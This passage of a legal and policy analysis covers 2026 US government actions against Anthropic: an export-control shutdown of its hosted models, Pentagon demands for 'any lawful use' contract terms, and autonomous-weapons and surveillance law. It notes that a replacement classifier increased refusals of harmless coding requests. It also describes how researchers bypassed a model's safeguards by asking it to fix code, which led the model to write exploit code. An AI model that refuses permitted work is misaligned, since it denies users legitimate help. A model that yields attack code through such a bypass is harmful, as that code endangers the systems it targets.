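A company has few grounds for challenging an export control in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can strike down most federal decisions if they are arbitrary, for instance because officials ignored the evidence. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals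 court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company had not shown a clear violation of the Export Control Reform Act.

If Anthropic had sued, the judge would probably have asked whether Commerce clearly lacked power over the use of a hosted model, not whether Anthropic's models were dangerous enough to justify the order. The government could therefore have won with a debatable reading of the law.

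### From June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic describes it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

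Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, who said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this result, and the tests covered only one report. But it named the models and the task, and officials gave no comparable detail in public.

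Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required an individual licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Commerce allowed 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's statements do not mention that deadline, only that the order took effect immediately. The firm's chronology also confuses Mythos 5 with the Claude Mythos Preview of April.

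The directive left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone that night and kept its older ones running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

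A US official confirmed the next day that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on Monday, June 15. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, giving outside lawyers their first look at its legal basis. That week, Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were in France for the Group of Seven summit. RUSI reports that Trump afterwards said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

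A June 18 letter to Commerce, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), said the department's action appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers. Security experts also published an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls.

Lutnick partly relented on Friday, June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the users were organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, which is understandable because officials knew who would be using it, while anyone could open an account for Fable 5.

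Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to major models, staff to work alongside official testers and a large amount of computing power.

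Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is CAISI's view, it is hard to see how the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls both to models and to providing access to them. Controls on access are harder to justify, because a customer who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or source code.

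The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review points out that in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that briefly seeing an item was not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone was not one. The bureau had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. For ordinary software, the rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable version of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

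Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might claim to control. The table combines his analysis with the objections in Harvard Law Review.

| What Commerce controls | Who needs a licence | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work directly with them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Strong, because the weights are the technology. Ordinary users never receive them |
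| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who would receive those answers | Plausible if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item. It does not obviously justify blocking harmless answers |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user, at home or in the United States | Weakest, because the bureau's past guidance points the other way |

The government's best argument rests on the dangerous answers a model can give. If a model writes working attack code for someone in Beijing, useful information has left the United States. Officials cannot approve millions of answers one at a time, so the Commerce Department could argue that when a model's safeguards let some dangerous answers through, it has to control access to the whole model.

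Commerce has a second argument because distillation can also transfer a model's abilities abroad, a risk Anthropic itself has often warned about. Commerce could also defend the order's worldwide scope because a restriction on accounts registered in China would be easy to avoid. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada. Lutnick's June 26 letter, which referred to "diversion risks", is consistent with that reasoning.

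These arguments might have satisfied a court looking only for a clear violation of the Act. They are less convincing as a reason for this order. Lutnick restricted two entire models without identifying the controlled items that their answers would help anyone build. Foreign laboratories can also try to distil other hosted models, which Commerce did not restrict. The case for blocking all access depends on how badly Fable 5's safeguards had failed, and the published evidence on that question favours Anthropic.

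Free speech is another ground for objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A customer could argue that it should protect a model's answers too, and that a licence requirement stops people from receiving information before anyone has shown it to be harmful. The government would reply that it was restricting a hacking tool, even if the tool might also express ideas. Courts have barely begun to consider how far the First Amendment covers the output of AI models. Congress barred presidents from restricting "informational materials" under economic sanctions law, but the Export Control Reform Act has no such limit.

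An objection about fair notice would probably have been weaker. Anthropic could not have known on June 9 that it needed a licence to serve foreign customers, but Lutnick threatened penalties only for failing to comply with the letter, which itself gave notice. Anthropic had a better complaint, which was that Lutnick had explained how to apply for a licence but not what the company had to fix.

### The Legion lawsuit and the November rule

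Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Legion is a California company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

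Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek a temporary order blocking it. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared a precedent that officials could later use against OpenAI or any other developer, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

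The court never ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case within about a week of the controls being lifted, according to a July 7 report (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Judges generally decline to rule on a dispute that has ended, so Commerce can avoid a ruling by lifting an order before a case gets far. No court is known to have since decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

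The matter remained unsettled after November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting the remote use of advanced chips by companies based in China and certain other countries. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale finds that the rule departs from that advice, and it questions whether the bureau has statutory authority for the whole rule. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to provide such authority, but the bill has not become law.

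The rule helps the government's case on models only a little. It covers remote use by treating a prohibited change in how a foreign data centre uses its chips as a new transfer of those chips. Commerce could not use that reasoning for a model that runs on servers in the United States. The same rule formally repealed Biden's control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The new rule took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An is-informed letter is still the obvious way for Commerce to stop another hosted model.

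### Why officials reach for export controls

According to Sacks, the administration had already asked Anthropic to act and the company had refused. Executive Order 14409 offered only a voluntary review, and Fable 5 was already public. A new regulation would have taken months, and a new statute probably longer. Lutnick could use an existing law to stop access the same evening by sending the company a letter.

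Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. Kessler said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to CAISI.

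The threat of a letter also gives officials leverage over other developers. Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June order. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and a long dispute could have alarmed investors and customers. HSF Kramer concludes that other developers may also get faster results by negotiating than by suing, which suggests Commerce can win concessions even when its legal position is uncertain.

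### What export controls do badly

Nationality is a poor test of who will misuse a model. An American criminal and a Canadian hospital's security engineer might ask Fable 5 for the same thing, but the directive restricted only the Canadian. The American lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two apart. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider similar checks. If those checks work, a future directive would leave a dangerous model available to every American user, and officials could no longer rely on export controls to withdraw a model completely.

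The controls also hindered people who could have helped. Rozenshtein warned that a ban covering Anthropic's foreign employees might shut out researchers needed to fix the problem, and the licence requirement did cover those employees for two weeks. The security experts who wrote to Commerce said the shutdown put defenders at a disadvantage. They accepted that Mythos-class models could find flaws and write working attacks, but said other models could too, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

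Commerce has much less control over models that anyone can download. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration. Attackers could have used Kimi throughout the 19 days. An export control can therefore delay the spread of an ability that only one American company has, but it does little once a published model has the same ability. Licensing foreign users also does not address harm that a model causes during its developer's own tests in the United States.

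Allies lost access overnight, and RUSI expects this to strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning models that a country controls itself. British companies, including the defence contractor BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. Poorer countries may choose Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Europe already worried about depending on American technology, but the shutdown gave foreign buyers a concrete reason to keep an alternative ready.

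Other developers can also learn very little from a private letter. Lutnick set no general threshold, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the action made it easier to suspect retaliation. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

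Congress could write a standard. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as reported in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have started drafting a shared score for jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposes four measures: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work, and higher on the third, because it needed little more than a request to fix some code. A shared score would have given Lutnick and Amodei something specific to argue about before the shutdown, although Commerce could still send a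 letter whatever the score.

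## Contract terms and the military's demand for any lawful use

An export control letter stops a developer from serving customers, but in contract disputes national security officials usually want the developer to keep supplying their agencies, without conditions on how they use the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over whether a company could sell the military a model and still forbid some legal uses of it.

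### How a usage policy enters a government contract

Frontier developers publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models. Ordinary customers accept the policy when they open an account. Government buyers often start from the same terms, because federal purchasing rules generally require agencies to accept a seller's standard software licence unless it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs. An agency can also receive the terms through a contractor. If Palantir, for example, builds an intelligence tool on Claude, Anthropic's terms bind Palantir, which passes them on to the agency.

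Developers can make exceptions for the government. In 2024, Anthropic said that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on domestic surveillance and on designing weapons.

A developer can enforce its limits on use through the contract, the model or the service. A contract term lets it complain or sue after a breach. A model trained to refuse certain requests can stop a use immediately, even one the contract allows. A developer that hosts the model can also filter requests or close the customer's account.

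Officials object to all of this for practical reasons. A commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse to help halfway through. Usage policies contain vague terms, and the company can change them. The Pentagon also wants several vendors, and it would have to track a different set of forbidden uses for each one. Officials often add that an aircraft maker does not tell the air force where to fly. The comparison is only partly fair, because aircraft makers do set limits on speed and load. But an aircraft maker cannot disable a plane in flight when the pilot exceeds those limits, whereas the developer of a hosted model can cut off access at any moment.

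### The memorandum of January 9

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned these objections into policy in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to give its three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Vendors were to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.

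Hegseth put the passage on usage policies under a heading about "responsible AI". He first ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, then said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He presented both as vendors imposing their values on the military, although a politically slanted answer and a ban on surveillance are different problems.

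He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether it met that deadline.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer can still object that a particular use is illegal, but it gives up the right to object to a legal use that it considers dangerous or wrong. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers decide first what is legal, and on a classified network the developer may never learn what the model did.

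Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Many of the Pentagon's limits on AI are internal policies, not statutes, so the department can change some of the rules that define acceptable use without asking Congress.

### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had a head start because Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. When the Pentagon asked for terms allowing any lawful use, Anthropic accepted most military work, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

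Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in a public statement on February 26, 2026. On surveillance, he argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important to national defence, but objected to them mainly because current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Anthropic had offered to help with research to improve that reliability. As far as the company knew, neither limit had held back the military's use of Claude.

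Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted permission to use Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that existing law and policy already covered Anthropic's concerns.

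Unclear cases seem to explain why neither side gave way. Otherwise, the Pentagon could easily have accepted the limits if it had no plans for either use, and Anthropic could have given them up and still relied on the law if they had never affected a mission. The *Washington Post* reported that Michael had asked whether Claude could help to shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that officials understood Amodei to say they could call the company to work it out. Anthropic denied this account and said it had agreed to missile defence. Whichever version is accurate, the example shows that officials feared having to consult the company in an emergency, since a missile would arrive within about half an hour. Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would interpret an unclear rule in its own favour.

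Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27. He threatened to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic said the Pentagon's last proposal looked like a compromise but contained legal wording that would let officials set the safeguards aside. *The Atlantic* later reported that one of the final disagreements was over the analysis of bulk data about Americans, including location records and credit card transactions.

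Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two limits, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects this order to the Pentagon's ultimatum. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation the same day, and Anthropic later challenged it in court.

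The two limits had still allowed extensive lethal use. The US military used Anthropic's AI to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which draws on the *Washington Post*. That makes it hard to describe Anthropic as unwilling to support combat.

### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

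OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the night of February 27. It later published excerpts, which allow use for all lawful purposes but bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The first version of the surveillance terms mostly listed laws that the Pentagon already had to follow.

After criticism from the public and some of its own staff, OpenAI negotiated an addition to its Pentagon contract in early March that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a further change to the contract. OpenAI said it would run the model only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff.

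xAI had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified work earlier in February, according to Axios. The Pentagon had already planned to put its Grok model on both classified and unclassified networks, as Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, note. Google followed in April. *The Information* reported that its contract permits any lawful government purpose and says the system should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". It also reported that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

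| Developer | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | Most military uses | No mass domestic surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons with current models |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with bought data | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
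| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No exception reported | No exception reported |

The full contracts are not public, so this comparison is provisional. OpenAI seems to have won a surveillance limit close to the one Anthropic wanted, and its wording on purchased data is unusually specific. But the word "deliberate" could still allow tracking that officials describe as incidental to another purpose. OpenAI's weapons term is weaker than Anthropic's because it restricts the military only where another rule already does.

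The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, but OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not loosen the contract. If a court agreed, the Pentagon would need OpenAI's consent to change those limits. Google's reported wording depends on what counts as "appropriate", and Google apparently does not get to decide that.

### NSPM-11 on shut-offs and termination

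The assurance pillar of Trump's NSPM-11 covers a vendor's usage policies and its technical control over a system. It requires that no company be able to block, degrade or materially modify a system in use "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The text published by the White House does not contain the phrase "any lawful use".

The last phrase is ambiguous. If it applies to everything in the list, a developer can keep a safety filter as long as the government knows about it and has approved it. If it applies only to modifying the system, a developer cannot keep any means of blocking use, even one the government has approved. OpenAI's control over its own safety systems fits the first reading much better.

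The safest way to comply would be to give the government its own copy of the model on government servers. The developer could not switch off that copy, but it also could not fix problems quickly, and thieves would have another set of weights to target. The copy would also become outdated, and because Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, agencies would have to keep testing and approving replacements.

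The memorandum's termination rule, in section 3(b), applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies. The rule covers subcontractors, so it could lead to a model's removal from a Palantir product even if the agency has no contract with the model's developer.

An agency can terminate a contract for convenience or for default. It can terminate for convenience when it no longer wants the contract, and it normally pays for work done and some closing costs. When it terminates for default, it claims that the contractor failed to perform. The contractor may then have to cover the extra cost of a replacement, and the default can count against it when it bids for other work. A developer that relies on a limit written into its contract has not failed to perform, so an agency that dislikes the limit would probably have to terminate for convenience.

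The order may be aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as Crowell & Moring describe it, but its wording is narrower. Turning down one contract is not repeated conduct, and a limit agreed in advance does not give a company the ability to disable a system. Agency heads can also grant waivers of up to a year, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence, but must report each one to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. With a waiver, an agency could continue to test a model whose developer it would not hire for combat work.

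Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI left Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies can buy through, tried to write a similar rule for civilian purchases. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) dates the first draft to March 6, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic. Contractors had seven days to comment.

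GSA's draft clause gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", overrode conflicting commercial terms, and barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though the company had bought access to the model through a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

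GSA softened the clause in a revised draft on June 17. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the licence now covers only the purposes in each contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. The draft also drops the ban on refusals and replaces a flat ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. GSA would give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating its contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

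The revised clause was still a proposal when Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) described it, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. GSA retreated only 12 days after NSPM-11. It buys office software from thousands of resellers who cannot change a developer's terms, so many could not have signed the earlier version. The Pentagon negotiates directly with a few developers, so it can press them much harder.

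### Whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful

No federal statute imposes a general ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The law of armed conflict applies to any weapon, so commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Using a weapon where it cannot meet those standards is illegal, whether a person or the weapon itself picks the target.

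The more detailed limits come from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January and aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

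Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might do this by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, such as tanks, and then letting the weapon find targets within those bounds. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, do not need that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

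Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon did not want weapons without human involvement described its intentions, but the directive permits such weapons if they pass the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions figured in the February dispute. Unclear definitions would have made a contractual ban hard to apply.

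NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He said the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and can be stopped. The Pentagon appears to have missed the deadline. RBC-Ukraine's *США і Росія домоглися, щоб людина не перевіряла обрані ШІ військові цілі*, citing the *Washington Post*, described the revision as still under way in late September, and no public report of a finished version had appeared by early December.

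Another gap in the directive matters more for companies that make language models. The directive governs weapons, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it has no specific testing rules for newer AI. If a model ranks 100 buildings as possible targets and an officer approves each in 20 seconds, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person made every decision. But the officer may not have had time to notice that one building was a school.

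Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The new text envisions systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

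Hegseth has since set up Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Fakti.bg reports that a draft United Nations text would have required a person to check certain AI-selected targets before a strike, but American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement in September. The draft was not binding, but the removal suggests that the administration wants to avoid limiting its options.

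### A worked example: bought location data

Many phone apps record where their users go. Data brokers buy and resell these records, usually labeled with a device number instead of a name. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of records for ten million phones in the United States. It asks a model to identify each owner from where the phone is at night, then list the person's workplace, doctor, place of worship and regular companions.

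**The Fourth Amendment** bars unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search someone's private information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to obtain at least seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company. The narrow decision concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over, and the justices said they were not considering collection for national security. Government lawyers argue that buying data on the open market is not a search. Critics reply that a year of someone's movements is equally revealing whether the government demands it or pays for it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such a purchase is a search.

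The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or **FISA**, requires a court order for several kinds of spying inside the United States, such as tapping an American's phone. It mostly regulates how an agency acquires information. The agency in this example intercepts nothing, because the apps have already collected the data. One part of FISA's definition of electronic surveillance covers other monitoring devices, but only where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy and police would need a warrant. Whether those conditions are met here depends on the question that *Carpenter* left open. The Stored Communications Act stops phone companies from simply giving customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover data brokers.

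Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, sets rules for intelligence agencies where no statute does. An agency may collect information about Americans only for an authorised purpose and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. It must use the least intrusive methods feasible. The order lets agencies collect publicly available information, which the Pentagon's procedures define to include information the public can buy. A commercial database can therefore count as public even though few people could afford it or would know it exists.

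**Agency rules** provide most of the remaining protection. The Pentagon's intelligence manual requires a link to an authorised mission, extra care with large or sensitive collections, and limits on how long staff keep information about Americans. It also forbids collecting information solely to monitor speech or protest protected by the First Amendment. In 2024, the Director of National Intelligence added safeguards for sensitive commercial data. These rules can work. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that its staff needed special permission to search its American location data and had received it five times in two and a half years. But agencies wrote most of these rules themselves and can loosen them.

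The purchase and analysis would therefore probably be lawful if the agency followed its procedures and had a genuine intelligence purpose, such as looking for a foreign spy's contacts, but probably unlawful if the aim was to list everyone who attended a protest. Much depends on what purpose officials record and who checks it.

AI increases how much officials can do under the same rules. Suppose a human analyst needs two hours to identify one phone's owner and work out their habits. Ten million phones would take 20 million hours, or about 10,000 analysts working for a year. If a model can do the job for one cent per phone, the total is $100,000. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic. The law was written when analysis was too expensive to use on most people, and nothing in it requires a new approval when that expense disappears.

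Parnell was right that warrantless wiretapping of the whole country is illegal, but it is not clear that the surveillance in this example is. It would seem to breach OpenAI's revised terms, at least if the agency meant to track Americans. Google's reported terms might allow it with enough human oversight, and no known term in xAI's agreement would prohibit it. NSPM-11 bars only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, so it adds little protection in this case. EPIC says the memorandum pays lip service to civil liberties.

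### Who should set the limits

There is a serious democratic argument for any lawful use. Voters elect the president and Congress and can vote them out, but they have no such control over Amodei or Altman. If a few executives could decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, they would hold a public power without being accountable to the public, and a future executive might use it for worse causes than privacy.

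This argument is strongest against a company that wants to approve operations one by one, or to withdraw a tool that soldiers already depend on. It is weaker against a limit that both sides agree to before the contract begins, because the government can refuse those terms and buy from someone else, as it did on February 27. Elected officials are entitled to decide what the military does, but that does not oblige every company to sell them the tools to do it.

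The argument also assumes that elected officials have set the limits. In both of Anthropic's cases, Congress has mostly left the details to the executive branch. Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and his department revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it.

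Internal rules also depend on the people who apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage, but the findings weaken the claim that existing policy makes contractual limits unnecessary.

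Contract terms have weaknesses of their own. A developer often cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it may not know that officials have broken its rules. It can also change its policies, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped a public pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, a little over a year before its classified agreement. And one company's limit doesn't protect people if a competitor will do the work without it.

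A statute would avoid these problems because it would bind every agency, whichever model it used. It would also change what "lawful" means, so contracts for any lawful use would normally become stricter without renegotiation. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence policy bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June, but the full Senate had not taken it up by mid-November (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense Readout*). If Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, the bill expires and the new Democratic committee leaders will have to start again.

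Lawmakers may also find it harder to learn how agencies use the models they buy. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 20, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. The order also requires contractors to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A developer worried about a lawful but alarming use of its model could need the administration's agreement before showing Congress the relevant messages.

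## Powers to exclude or compel a company, and what the courts have allowed

An agency that dislikes a developer's terms can buy from someone else. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further with Anthropic. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its models without limits, then excluded it under two statutes on supply-chain risk. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down the first exclusion as illegal retaliation and another had upheld the second.

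### The two exclusion statutes

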